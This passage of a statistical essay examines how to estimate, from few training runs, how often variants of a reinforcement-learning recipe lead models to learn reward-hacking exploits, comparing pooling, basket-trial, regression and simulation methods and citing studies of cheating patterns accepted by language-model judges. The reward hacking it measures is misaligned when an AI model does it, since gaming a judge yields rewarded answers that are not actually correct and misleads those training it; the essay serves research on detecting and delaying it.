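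NIST's analysis also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to one question, as ρ does for training runs. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, gives an example of two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models answered any one question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. The reverse was true for questions about logical fallacies. In terms of the training-run model, the two tasks have about the same μ but different ρ.

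*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a beta-binomial model in which each AI model's probabilities of a correct answer on different tasks are drawn from one beta distribution. In a simulated example, this hierarchical model correctly found that model B was better than model A, and a method without a prior did not. But most of the correct result came from the prior, which carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task and already put B at 52.5% and A at 50%. With an equally strong prior at 50% for both, the estimated difference would have been about 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.3.

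Default priors like these would pool exploit counts too strongly. When comparing domains, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts about two thirds of its weight on a standard deviation below 0.1 in log odds. Around an average of 6%, a standard deviation of 0.1 means that about two thirds of variants lie between 5.5% and 6.6%. For their real benchmark data, Longjohn and colleagues use priors on α and β that each have a mean of 10,000. Thousands of answers per task can outweigh such priors, but ten runs per variant cannot, so a team that copied either one would get nearly complete pooling.

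The closest match in the size of the counts is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI models on five laboratory tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because such small counts provide little information, the researchers then fitted a model with partial pooling across the five tasks. The estimated ratio was 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, and 1.42 for a typical new task of the same kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

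Pooling narrowed the interval and moved the estimate from slight harm to a modest benefit, because people with AI did better on four of the five tasks. Whether this made the estimate more accurate depends on how similar the tasks are. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results. They compared several models and found that the overall estimates agreed but those for individual tasks did not. This disagreement matters to a team that uses pooling to rank its variants, because the ranking depends on the individual estimates.

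All four studies pool across tasks, questions or AI models rather than across repeated trainings of a recipe. Longjohn and colleagues say that they assess finished models, not training procedures, and that repeating the training of large models to measure its variability would cost too much.

An older study, *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016), is closer to this problem. It compared pairs of small classifiers on many data sets with repeated cross-validation, which divides a data set into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out and then rotates, so every result comes from a newly trained classifier. The model partially pools the difference in accuracy across data sets, using a Student distribution to allow for an occasional data set far from the rest. The paper proves that shrinkage reduces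 the mean squared error even though the training sets overlap, which correlates the results.

Corani and colleagues measured average accuracy, which varies smoothly and is roughly normal, whereas an exploit count from ten runs is often zero. No published study appears to partially pool counts of training runs that learned an exploit. Toxicologists can get a value of M from decades of data on untreated rats, but a team with five recipes has to estimate it from those recipes or assume one.

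## Pooling only with variants that look alike

The beta-binomial model draws every variant's probability from one distribution, even if one variant is quite unlike the rest. Suppose the team trains a sixth variant, F, ten times and four runs exploit. If the team keeps the distribution fitted on A through E, its estimate for F is about 17%, less than half the observed 40%. If it refits the distribution with F included, the moment estimate of M falls from about 20 to 5 and the estimate for F rises to 31%. But the refit also weakens the pooling among the other five variants, so E's estimate rises from 10.6% to 17.2% although its runs have not changed.

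Statisticians ran into this problem in basket trials of cancer drugs. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) repeats Freidlin and Korn's 2013 criticism that a plain hierarchical model tends to shrink group estimates too far towards the common mean, which can lead to the drug being declared effective in groups that do not respond to it. Several later methods treat how similar the groups are as uncertain and use the counts to help decide which groups to pool.

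### A shared distribution or one of its own

*Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2015) proposed a mixture now usually called EXNEX, for exchangeable/non-exchangeable. With probability w, a variant's p comes from the shared distribution. With probability 1 − w, it comes from the variant's own vague distribution, and the other variants provide no information about it. The original model uses normal distributions for the log odds, but the calculation is easier to follow with beta distributions.

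Let the shared distribution be Beta(1.2, 18.8), which is the fit to A to E rounded to a mean of 6% and an M of 20. Let the variant's own distribution be Beta(1, 1), which makes all values of p equally likely, and let w be 0.5. For F, the team first works out how probable four exploits in ten runs are under each distribution. Under the shared one the beta-binomial formula gives 0.94%. Under Beta(1, 1) every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely, so the probability is 1/11, or 9.1%. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that F belongs with the others:

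0.5 × 0.0094/(0.5 × 0.0094 + 0.5 × 0.0909) = 9%

If F belongs, its estimate is (1.2 + 4)/(20 + 10), or 17%. If it does not, its estimate is (1 + 4)/(2 + 10), or 42%. Weighting these by 9% and 91% gives 39%. The same steps for other counts give:

| Exploits in 10 runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the variant belongs | 87% | 74% | 51% | 26% | 9% |
| Estimate, plain partial pooling | 4.0% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% |
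| Estimate, mixture | 4.6% | 9.8% | 17.6% | 28.3% | 39.4% |

The mixture barely changes F's estimate and still pools A, B and D, whose estimates rise only from 4.0% to 4.6%. E's probability of belonging goes from 50% to 51%, because two exploits in ten runs are about equally probable under both distributions. E's count therefore doesn't help the team decide whether to pool it.

The results also depend on w. With w = 0.9, the probability that F belongs is 48% and its estimate drops to 30%. With w = 0.1, the estimate is 41%. Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, note that trial designers rarely have good prior information about w and usually fix it at 0.5. They add, citing Neuenschwander and colleagues, that giving w a prior distribution instead makes little difference to the results.

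More runs settle whether F belongs to the shared distribution, but not whether E does. If E had 20 exploits in 100 runs, the probability that it belongs would still be 38%. Further runs at the same rate would never bring that probability below about 34%, because the shared distribution produces variants with p = 20% about half as often as Beta(1, 1) does. After those 100 runs, whether E belongs would barely change its estimate, which is 17.7% if it does and 20.6% if it does not.

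The 9% figure for F assumes that the shared distribution is known. A full analysis estimates the distribution along with everything else, so an unlike variant can widen it enough to fit inside. Refitting the distribution to all six variants gives a 33% probability that F belongs.

Daniells and colleagues saw something similar when they reanalysed the vemurafenib trial, in which lung cancers had often responded and colorectal cancers had not. Every group started with a 0.50 probability of belonging, which the analysis lowered to 0.36 for lung cancer and left at 0.50 for colorectal cancer. The mixture still reduced the pooling. It estimated the colorectal response rate at 5.9%, compared with 9.7% from a plain hierarchical model and 0.9% from a separate analysis. Because the probabilities moved so little, most of this reduction probably came from the researchers' choice of 0.50 and not from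 the patients' responses.

A mixture can also have more than one shared distribution. Wojciekowski, in *Reproducing Parts of Neuenschwander et al. (2016)*, sets up a four-group trial with one shared distribution centred on a response rate of 10% and another on 30%. Each has a weight of 0.25, and the group's own distribution has the remaining 0.5. This would suit a family of recipes in which some variants almost never lead to exploits and others often do, but the team would need a rough idea of both levels in advance.

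### Averaging over which variants agree

Under the mixture, each variant either joins the common group or is estimated separately. Multisource exchangeability models instead allow any two variants to have the same exploit rate or different ones. Hobbs and Landin (2018) adapted these models to basket trials from a method for adding outside data to one main study. *Analyzing Basket Trials under Multisource Exchangeability Assumptions* (Kane, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation and a software package for it.

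The model lists every pattern of agreement among the variants. Five variants form ten pairs, and each pair either agrees or does not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 patterns. For each pattern, the model pools the runs of the variants that agree and calculates the probability of the observed counts. By default, each pair has a prior probability of 0.5 of agreeing. Bayes' rule gives each pattern a weight, and each variant's estimate is the weighted average over all patterns. Because the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of groups, Kane and colleagues recommend the exact calculation only for fewer than seven groups, and sampling for seven or more.

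They applied it to six groups from the vemurafenib trial, including a colorectal group that also received a second drug, cetuximab:

| Group | Responses | Probability of agreeing with bile duct group |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 8 of 19 | 0.23 |
| Two rare blood-cell diseases | 6 of 14 | 0.24 |
| Thyroid cancer | 2 of 7 | 0.54 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Colorectal cancer, two drugs | 1 of 26 | 0.63 |
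| Bile duct cancer | 1 of 8 | – |

The model gave a probability of 0.94 that the lung and blood-cell groups were alike, and 0.002 that the lung and colorectal groups were. The estimate for the ten colorectal patients was as precise as one from about 49 patients. But for bile duct cancer, with one response in eight patients, the probabilities of being like each of the other groups were all between 0.23 and 0.64. Its estimate was only as precise as one from about 10.5 patients, so pooling added the equivalent of two or three patients. The smallest groups need pooling most, but their counts give the least evidence about which other groups resemble them.

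The team's own table has the same difficulty. A related method, Bayesian model averaging, considers every way of dividing the variants into sets that share one p. For six variants there are 203 ways. Four of them, with Beta(1, 1) as the prior for each set's p, show how much can depend on the division:

| Division of the six variants | Probability of the counts, relative to the first row | Estimate for E | Estimate for F |
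|---|---|---|---|
| All six alike | 1 | 13% | 13% |
| F alone, A to E alike | 10 | 8% | 42% |
| E and F alike, A to D alike | 18 | 32% | 32% |
| All six different | 0.14 | 25% | 42% |

The counts are strong evidence against treating all six variants as alike, but much weaker evidence about whether E belongs with F. They are only 1.7 times as probable if E is grouped with F as they are if F is left alone, yet the estimate for E is 32% in the first case and 8% in the second. Averaging over the divisions gives an estimate in between, which depends heavily on the prior probability of each division.

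### Discounting the other variants' runs

Power priors are simpler. The analyst counts each run of another variant as a fraction of a run. Ibrahim and Chen proposed this in 2000 to use data from earlier trials, raising the likelihood of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. For counts, this means multiplying the other variant's exploits and runs by that power, as Schmitt and Baumann (2024) show in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*.

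Variant E had 2 exploits in 10 runs, and the other four original variants together had 1 in 40. At a fraction of 0.25, those 40 runs count as 10 runs with 0.25 exploits. Ignoring the small contribution of the initial prior, E's estimate is then 2.25/20, or 11%. It would be 20% at a fraction of 0 and 6%, the combined rate, at a fraction of 1.

A fixed fraction is easy to explain and check, but it can still add a lot of data when the other variants have many runs. If the other four variants had 10 exploits in 400 runs, a fraction of 0.25 would add 100 runs to E's ten, and the estimate would be 4.1%. In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, a review of 218 methods, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) list as a weakness of power priors that a large source can dominate the result even when it conflicts with the new data. A hierarchical model limits the influence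 of the other data. With M = 20.5, E's own ten runs keep at least about a third of the weight, however many runs the other variants have.

Wang and colleagues also show that, with only one other source, the two approaches give the same result when the fraction is 1/(1 + 2v/s), where v is the variance between sources and s is the sampling variance of the other source's estimate. The formula is for normally distributed measurements. Applied roughly to exploit counts, where v/s is n/M, it becomes M/(M + 2n). With M = 20.5, ten runs of another variant should be weighted at about 0.51 and so count as about five runs, while a hundred should be weighted at about 0.09 and count as about nine. So a team that uses one fraction for all its variants is implicitly assuming that those with more runs are more alike.

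Some analysts let the data choose the fraction. They can give it a prior distribution of its own, but Wang and colleagues report that how far the data then move it depends on that prior and on the amount of data, and that it's often unclear how to justify the prior. Others calculate the fraction from how similar the observed rates are. One formula that Schmitt and Baumann tested is:

fraction = 1/(1 + exp(a + b · ln S))

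Here S is the difference between the two observed rates, multiplied by the fourth root of the larger group's size, and a and b are settings. For groups of 10 to 30 patients, the best settings were a = 4 and b = 4.5. With these settings, for a variant with no exploits in ten runs, the fraction of another ten-run variant's data counted would be 1 if that variant also had none, 0.66 if it had two and 0.08 if it had four.

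F would therefore get little from A, B and D. But those three would be completely pooled with one another because they all have zero exploits. With only ten runs per variant, the similarity of two counts is weak evidence about the similarity of the recipes. Two variants that both have p = 20% get the same count in ten runs only 22% of the time.

### False positives and power in simulations

Researchers compare these methods by simulating trials in which they know the true response rates. A false positive occurs when the method declares an ineffective drug effective in a group. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect. For a team that flags variants with a high p, a false positive is a safe variant flagged as risky, and low power means that risky variants often go unflagged.

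Daniells and colleagues simulated five groups of 13 patients, with a response rate of 15% where the drug did not work and 45% where it did. They set each method's threshold to give 10% false positives when the drug worked in no group. When it worked in one group, the false positive rate in the others rose to 16.9% with the plain hierarchical model, 13.2% with model averaging and 11.8% with the mixture at w = 0.5. When it worked in two to four groups, the plain model's rate ranged from 21.6% to 42.1%, while the mixture's rate was 16.1% with four. When the drug worked in every group, the mixture had 92.2% power, compared with 88.0% for separate analysis.

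In a second simulation they drew each group's true rate at random, either from 0 to 15% or from 35 to 50%:

| Method | False positives | Power | All five groups judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 2.3% | 81.5% | 57.6% |
| Plain hierarchical model | 5.0% | 87.5% | 63.1% |
| Model averaging | 4.5% | 86.9% | 62.6% |
| Mixture, w = 0.5 | 3.2% | 86.0% | 63.6% |

The mixture kept most of the gain in power and added fewer false positives, but it beat the plain model in correct judgements by only half a point. The gap between the true rates, 15% and 35%, may also have made the groups easier to sort than variants of a training recipe would be.

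Daniells and colleagues tried to improve the mixture by setting each group's w according to how closely its counts match the others', and by leaving out any group whose observed rate is too far from every other group's. The strictest version pools a group only if another group has exactly the same observed rate. With 13 patients per group, it kept the false positive rate at or below 11.2%. When the groups had different sizes, exact matches were rare and this version gained almost no power over analyzing each group separately.

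Schmitt and Baumann also simulated a case like that of one bad variant among several clean ones. Of five groups of 10 to 30 patients, only one group of ten had a raised response rate, 40% instead of 15%. The plain hierarchical model and the mixture each detected it 24% of the time, and power priors with the formula above detected it 39% of the time. Separate analysis would have done about as well as the power priors. Flagging a group of ten only if at least five patients respond has a 1% false positive rate and detects a true rate of 40% in 37% of trials. So a team that pooled with the hierarchical model or the mixture would be more likely to miss the bad variant than one that analyzed each variant separately.

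The mixture did no better than the plain model here because of how the researchers tuned it. They chose the settings that gave the most correct decisions on average over six patterns of response rates, which led to a w of 0.8 or 0.9, where the two models behave almost identically. The average also varied little across methods. With group sizes of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the number of correct decisions out of five ranged from 4.15 for model averaging to 4.24 for a power prior that limits how much a large group can influence the estimate for a small one.

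That limit mattered more when the treatments were ineffective in the two smallest groups but mostly effective in the larger ones. In that case, the power prior gave false positives in the small groups 32% of the time without the limit and about 17% with it.

The best method thus depends on which errors the team most wants to avoid. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) tunes one pooling method to twelve definitions of success. For a trial with three groups of 24 patients, some definitions led to pooling across a wide range of response rates, others to pooling only between very similar groups, and two to no pooling at all. The paper also gives a counterexample showing that no test is the most powerful in every scenario. Few trials use these methods so far. The paper cites a recent review that found 12 trials with this kind of pooling between their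 arms.

With ten runs per variant, the team's prior judgement of which variants are alike will often matter more than the counts. The methods let the team enter that judgement separately for each variant, for example by giving a w of 0.9 to a variant with a slightly different learning rate and a w of 0.2 to one with a rewritten reward. Kane and colleagues' software accepts a different prior probability for each pair of variants. But the team has to choose these numbers itself, from what it knows about the recipes.

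## Explaining differences between variants by features of the recipe

Selective pooling relies on the counts and the team's judgement about which variants are alike. The team also knows exactly how its recipes differ, because it wrote them. A regression can use this knowledge to predict each variant's exploit probability from features of its recipe, so the team has to pool only the differences that the features don't explain.

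### Known differences as predictors

When Lindley and Smith presented their method in 1972, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected that it was unrealistic to treat schools as exchangeable, because existing records showed that they differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, answers that a school's past records can go into the model as a predictor. A commenter on the post adds that leaving out a known predictor amounts to assuming its coefficient is exactly zero. Another describes exchangeability as a choice of what information to use. A clinical trial known only to be in Cochrane's database is exchangeable with every other trial there, but once it is known to be a phase 2 trial, it is exchangeable only with the other phase 2 trials.

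Suppose that variants A to E differ only in learning rate, and that each has twice the learning rate of the one before. Any two of them may still look exchangeable, but the five together are not, because D's probability most likely lies between C's and E's whichever way the trend goes. The usual regression for such a trend is:

logit p_i = a + b · log(learning rate of i) + u_i

u_i ~ Normal(0, s)

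Here logit p is the log odds, and the count x_i is binomial as before. The terms are:

- a is the log odds of an exploit at a reference learning rate, for which C's will do.
- b is the slope. If the logarithm of the learning rate is to base 2, b is the change in log odds for each doubling, and each doubling multiplies the odds by e^b.
- u_i is the leftover difference between variant i and the line, from everything that the learning rate does not capture.
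- s is the typical size of these leftovers. With s = 0.5, about two thirds of the variants with a predicted probability of 6% have true probabilities between 3.7% and 9.5%.

Only the residuals u_i have to be exchangeable. The model shrinks each variant towards the regression line instead of towards the overall average. If s is zero, every variant lies on the line, and if s is very large, each variant's estimate depends almost entirely on its own count.

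The standard example uses radon, a radioactive gas that enters houses from the ground. Gelman (2005), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, analysed measurements from 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties. The model predicts a county's radon level from the uranium in its soil, plus a term for each county that captures the variation uranium doesn't explain. When Gelman left out one county at a time and predicted its average, the typical error was 0.40 on a log scale, compared with 0.50 for complete pooling.

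Breheny's lecture notes on the same data, *Group-level predictors*, report that adding uranium to the model reduced the standard deviation of the leftover spread between counties from 0.33 to 0.16, and the correlation between two houses in the same county from 0.16 to 0.04. This correlation corresponds to the spread ρ for training runs, so M = 1/ρ − 1 applies. When estimating one county, the evidence from other counties was worth about 5 houses without uranium in the model and more than 20 with it.

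The same calculation for the team's five variants, with the line fitted by maximum likelihood, gives:

| Variant | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate relative to C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Exploits in 10 runs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Partial pooling without the learning rate | 4.0% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| Regression on the learning rate | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 17.3% |

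The regression slope is 0.92, so each doubling of the learning rate multiplies the odds of an exploit by about 2.5. Variants A and D both had no exploits in ten runs, so the beta-binomial model gives them the same estimate. In the regression, D's estimate is about 15 times A's because D's learning rate lies between those of C and E.

The line also removes the apparent spread. The chi-square statistic was 5.67 with four degrees of freedom when all variants shared one probability, and it is 2.56 with three degrees of freedom when measured from the line. Chance alone would produce 3 on average, so the moment estimate of the leftover spread is zero and the estimates in the last row lie on the line.

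But three exploits are very weak evidence for a trend. If the learning rate had no effect, they would be at least this concentrated at the high end 7.5% of the time, and at least this concentrated at either end 15% of the time. The approximate 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.31 to 2.16, so even its direction is uncertain. The regression's interval for E's p is about 4% to 49%, not much narrower than the 2.5% to 55.6% from E's ten runs alone. For a recipe with twice E's learning rate, the regression predicts a p of 35%, with an interval from 4% to 86%. Even that interval assumes that the trend is a straight line in log odds and that recipes don't vary around that line.

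### When the slope becomes infinite

In this table, the estimated slope is finite only because of C's single exploit. If that run had been clean, E's two exploits would be the only ones, and the likelihood would be highest with p = 20% for E and p = 0 for the other four. No finite slope gives these probabilities, but a steeper line always comes closer, so the maximum likelihood estimate would be infinite.

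Statisticians call this separation. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) gives the usual definitions. Separation is complete when some combination of the predictors is positive for every run with an exploit and negative for every run without one. It is quasi-complete when the combination may also be zero for runs of both kinds, as it would be here for E's two exploits and eight clean runs. At least one estimate is infinite if and only if the data are separated in one of these two ways. *Bring More Data!*, a paper on removing separation with larger samples, describes the simplest case as a table of two groups and two outcomes in which one count is zero. Any comparison of a variant that had exploits with one that had none has this form.

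Software may not show that an estimate is infinite. Kosmidis and Firth estimated the strength of basketball teams from early results in the 2014–15 season, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. A standard program reported Philadelphia's strength as −19.24 with a standard error of 844.97 and gave no warning, although both values should have been infinite. Anyone who used these numbers in the usual test would find no evidence that Philadelphia was weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of 17.

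Adding runs to the clean variant helps only if one of them contains an exploit. If the variant's p is 1%, ten more runs have about a 10% chance of including one. Dropping the predictor that causes the problem is worse. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) repeats Zorn's warning that this typically removes the strongest predictors from the model.

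One solution is Firth's penalty, which adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix to the log-likelihood. The information matrix measures how precisely the data determine the coefficients. For two variants, A and E, the penalty is ½ · log[p_A(1 − p_A) · p_E(1 − p_E)] plus a constant. It goes to minus infinity as p_A approaches zero, so the penalised estimate can't be zero. The penalty has the same effect as adding half an exploit and half a clean run to each variant, which makes A's estimate 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Kosmidis and Firth proved that the penalised estimates are finite whenever no predictor is redundant.

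Firth's penalty pulls every probability towards one half, which tends to make estimates for rare events too high. In *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026) study infections after joint surgery in 2,717 patients. The penalty raised their estimate of the infection risk if every patient smoked from 1.7% to 2.2%. They recommend two corrections that make the average predicted probability match the observed rate, one of which keeps the penalised slopes and refits only the intercept.

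Gelman and colleagues put a mild prior on the slope instead. They reason that one input rarely changes the log odds by more than about 5, which is enough to move a probability from 1% to 50%. Their default prior is a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very long tails, with centre 0 and scale 2.5. It gives about 70% probability to changes smaller than 5 and 16% to changes larger than 10. For a numerical input such as the logarithm of the learning rate, these are the changes in log odds when the input rises by two standard deviations. The intercept gets a much wider prior, with scale 10, which hardly pulls the overall rate towards one half.

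For A, with no exploits in ten runs, and E, with two, the methods give:

| Method | Difference in log odds | A | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | 0% | 20% |
| Firth's penalty | 1.82 | 4.5% | 22.7% |
| Firth's penalty, intercept refitted | 1.82 | 3.2% | 16.8% |
| Cauchy prior (most probable values) | 1.60 | 3.9% | 16.6% |

All three remedies give reasonable estimates, but the data provide little basis for choosing among them. The finite slope comes mostly from the penalty or the prior, which can matter even without separation. Gelman and colleagues refitted data from an experiment in which 20 animals received one of four doses of a poison, five animals per dose. Their prior reduced the estimated slope from 10.2 to 5.4 and its standard error from 6.4 to 2.2. An experiment with five runs at each of four learning rates would be about as sensitive to the prior.

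The leftover term can cause the same trouble. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, note that maximum likelihood in these models often gives infinite slopes and a leftover spread that is zero or infinite. They propose a penalty on both that keeps the estimates finite. *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data* (2016) reports that when the software fails to converge, researchers tend to drop leftover terms because they assume the larger model is wrong, although a failure to converge doesn't show that. A team that drops u_i is assuming that the learning rate explains every difference between its variants, and its intervals will be too narrow if that is false.

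### How many features a few variants can support

Real variants often differ in more than the learning rate. They may also differ in the environment version, the size of the starting model, or the number of sampled answers per problem. Each feature adds a coefficient to the regression. Cochrane repeats the usual advice to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in a regression across studies, and warns that even ten may be too few when the characteristic is unevenly distributed. By this rule, the team's five variants are too few to include even one feature, while the 33 recipes of Deng and colleagues could be enough for three.

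*Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015) analyses seven randomised experiments on small loans and has an extreme version of this problem, with more site features than sites. It uses a strong prior to push the coefficients towards zero. A team with five variants and eight features can do the same, but the model will then use very little of what the team knows about the recipes.

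The coefficients can also be misleading. Gelman found that Minnesota counties where more houses have basements tended to have less radon, after adjusting for soil uranium and whether each house had a basement. Within a county, though, houses with basements have about twice as much radon as those without. A county's share of houses with basements is probably a proxy for something else, such as soil type. Cochrane notes that comparisons between studies are observational even when each study is randomised, and that no analysis can separate the effects of two characteristics that always occur together.

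A team is in a better position than a reviewer because it chooses the recipes. If it trains every learning rate in both the old and the new environment, it can estimate the two effects separately. If it instead raises the learning rate and changes the environment together, the slope will combine both effects.

### A score based on how exploits take hold

A team can also avoid the shortage of variants by calculating, from several features of the recipe, a single number that ought to predict exploits. Lyu and colleagues did this in their study of language-model judges. They multiplied how often the starting model produces a cheating pattern by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 sampled answers per training step, their exposure score is:

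exposure = 256 × (share of the starting model's answers that show the pattern) × (share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct)

The result, called exposure, is the expected number of rewarded cheating answers per step at the start of training. For example, in one run the pattern that took hold had an exposure of 3.3, since the starting model produced it in 2.13% of its answers and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The judge accepted another pattern on 90% of problems, but the model produced it in only 0.59% of its answers, so its exposure was 1.4.

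The score can be computed without a training run that uses the judge as reward. Lyu and colleagues tested each judge on 471 problems and sampled 4,000 answers from each starting model, about 5% of the answers in one run. Unlike samples from a finished model, these answers describe the starting model, a part of the recipe that is the same for every seed.

Exploits took hold in 12 of the main runs, and in each the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in 6 of the 12, and the model's production rate alone in 2. The paper also used the highest exposure among a run's patterns to predict whether the run would have any exploit. Of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted exploits, 13 had a highest exposure of at least 1.92, and 12 of those had an exploit. None of the 8 runs below 1.92 did.

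This makes the threshold look better than the evidence warrants, because 1.92 is the lowest exposure at which an exploit occurred in the 12 core runs, which are among the 21. Cochrane advises choosing a cut-point independently of the difference it is supposed to show. The other 9 runs are a fairer test because they used three judges that played no part in setting the threshold. The threshold was right for 8 of those 9 runs, since 5 of the 6 runs above it had exploits and none of the 3 below it did. If the threshold had no predictive value, all five runs with exploits would fall above it about 5% of the time. That figure assumes that the runs are independent, which is only roughly true because they share starting models.

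Lyu and colleagues also fitted a regression with leftover variation, to predict when an exploit takes hold. With t for the training step and x for the exposure, it is:

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 · log x

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the time until the exploit takes hold, with a residual standard deviation of 0.38. Predictions from the fitted line were recorded before ten further runs. For an exposure of 3.3, the line predicted step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and the exploit took hold at step 60. The predicted pattern was right in nine of the ten runs, and all nine exploits fell inside their windows. But in the six runs with the fewest planted exploits, the exploit took hold at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. Some difference from the earlier runs shifted all six in the same direction, which a residual drawn independently for each run doesn't allow for.

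The score fails on easy problems. Patterns there had exposures as high as 9.4, nearly five times the threshold, and none took hold. An accepted exploit stands out less on easy problems, because most other answers in its group are correct. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of answers to hard problems and 61–67% of answers to easy ones. A second score allows for this:

expected advantage = (production rate) × (f − q)/√(q(1 − q))

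Here f and q are the judge's acceptance rates for the pattern and for all of the starting model's answers, respectively. Suppose the model produces a pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The exposure is 3.1 whether the problems are hard or easy. On hard problems, where q is typically 21%, the expected advantage is 0.019. On easy ones, where q is typically 64%, it is −0.002, so training would make the pattern slightly rarer.

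In the core runs, 97.4% of the time, a pattern that took hold had higher exposure than one that did not. For expected advantage, this rose to 99.3%, mostly because expected advantage is low for the easy-problem patterns. Lyu and colleagues report this as a secondary analysis. A regression on exposure alone, fitted on hard problems, would have given a confident but wrong forecast for easy ones. Leaving out difficulty amounts to assuming that its coefficient is zero, and the hard-problem runs could not have shown that this assumption was wrong.

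They also ran into separation. The pattern with the highest exposure always won, so a regression that predicts the winning pattern has no finite best coefficient, and the usual significance tests for it are unreliable. They compared the scores by counting how often each one predicted the right pattern.

The relationship comes from one 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems. Without planting, exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every cheating answer, so this is weak evidence about how rare exploits emerge on their own.

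### Simulating the training process

In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a higher rate of exploiting before training did not reliably mean that exploiting took over sooner. So they share a simulator, SimHack, between recipes instead of a slope. It models how the rate changes during training.

For each training problem, SimHack keeps the probabilities that the model solves it, exploits it, or does neither. At each simulated step, it uses the current probabilities to draw answers for the problems that the recipe schedules. It then updates the probabilities for all the problems, because training on one problem also changes how the model handles others. Parameters learned from real runs determine how strongly an exploit or a correct answer on one problem affects each of the others.

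Deng and colleagues learned these numbers from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. To predict results for the 4-billion-parameter model, they sampled its answers before training to get the starting probabilities, put in the new recipe's problem order, learning rate and number of answers per problem, and simulated 100 runs. The two models therefore share the rules of change but have separate starting probabilities. The learning rate needs no fitted slope because it scales the size of each simulated update.

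On eight recipes for the larger model, the simulator not only had a smaller error than five real runs of each recipe but also ranked the recipes better:

| Prediction | Average error in the median onset step | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |

The rank correlation is 1 when the predicted order of the recipes matches the observed order exactly. The simulator was closer for six of the eight recipes, slightly worse for one and tied for one. The tied recipe had the lowest learning rate, and both predictions had zero error for it. If exploits never reach half of the sampled answers in a run, the onset is counted as the last step, and this probably happened in most runs of that recipe. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

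Five real runs predict poorly partly because Deng and colleagues scored them against only five others. If medians behaved like averages, the median of all ten runs would have had an error of about 12%, since two halves of a sample differ from each other by twice as much as either differs from the whole. The simulator's 11.3% is therefore about as good as this test can measure. The two predictions were almost equally good as early warnings. The simulator scored 0.079 and the five real runs 0.083 (lower is better) on predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset.

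The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, whereas five real runs of all eight recipes would take nearly 2,000. The simulator also requires answers sampled from the larger model, but only once per starting model. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to search for problem orders that delay exploiting, then trained with the four most promising. Exploiting began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

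These results apply to a narrow set of recipes. The simulator's learned numbers are specific to each training problem, so it cannot make predictions about problems that were not in the original runs. All eight test recipes used the same problems and environment as the ten small runs. For a second environment with a different flaw, Deng and colleagues refitted the simulator on five runs from that environment.

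The simulator also predicts the time of onset rather than a count of exploits. In principle, a team could estimate p as the share of simulated runs that reach the onset before a fixed step, and use that estimate as a predictor in its regression, with u_i to account for the simulator's errors. Deng and colleagues did not test it this way. Their error measure would be useless for rare exploits. When only 3 of 50 runs exploit, the median onset is the last step for almost every recipe, so a simulator that never produced an exploit would have zero error on those recipes.

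## Can a few runs show how much variants differ?

Partial pooling, selective pooling and regression all need a value for how much variants differ beyond chance. For variants A to E, the moment estimate of the spread ρ was 0.0465, which gave a prior strength M of about 20 runs. This estimate is based on three exploits, two of them in E.

### How one run can decide the method

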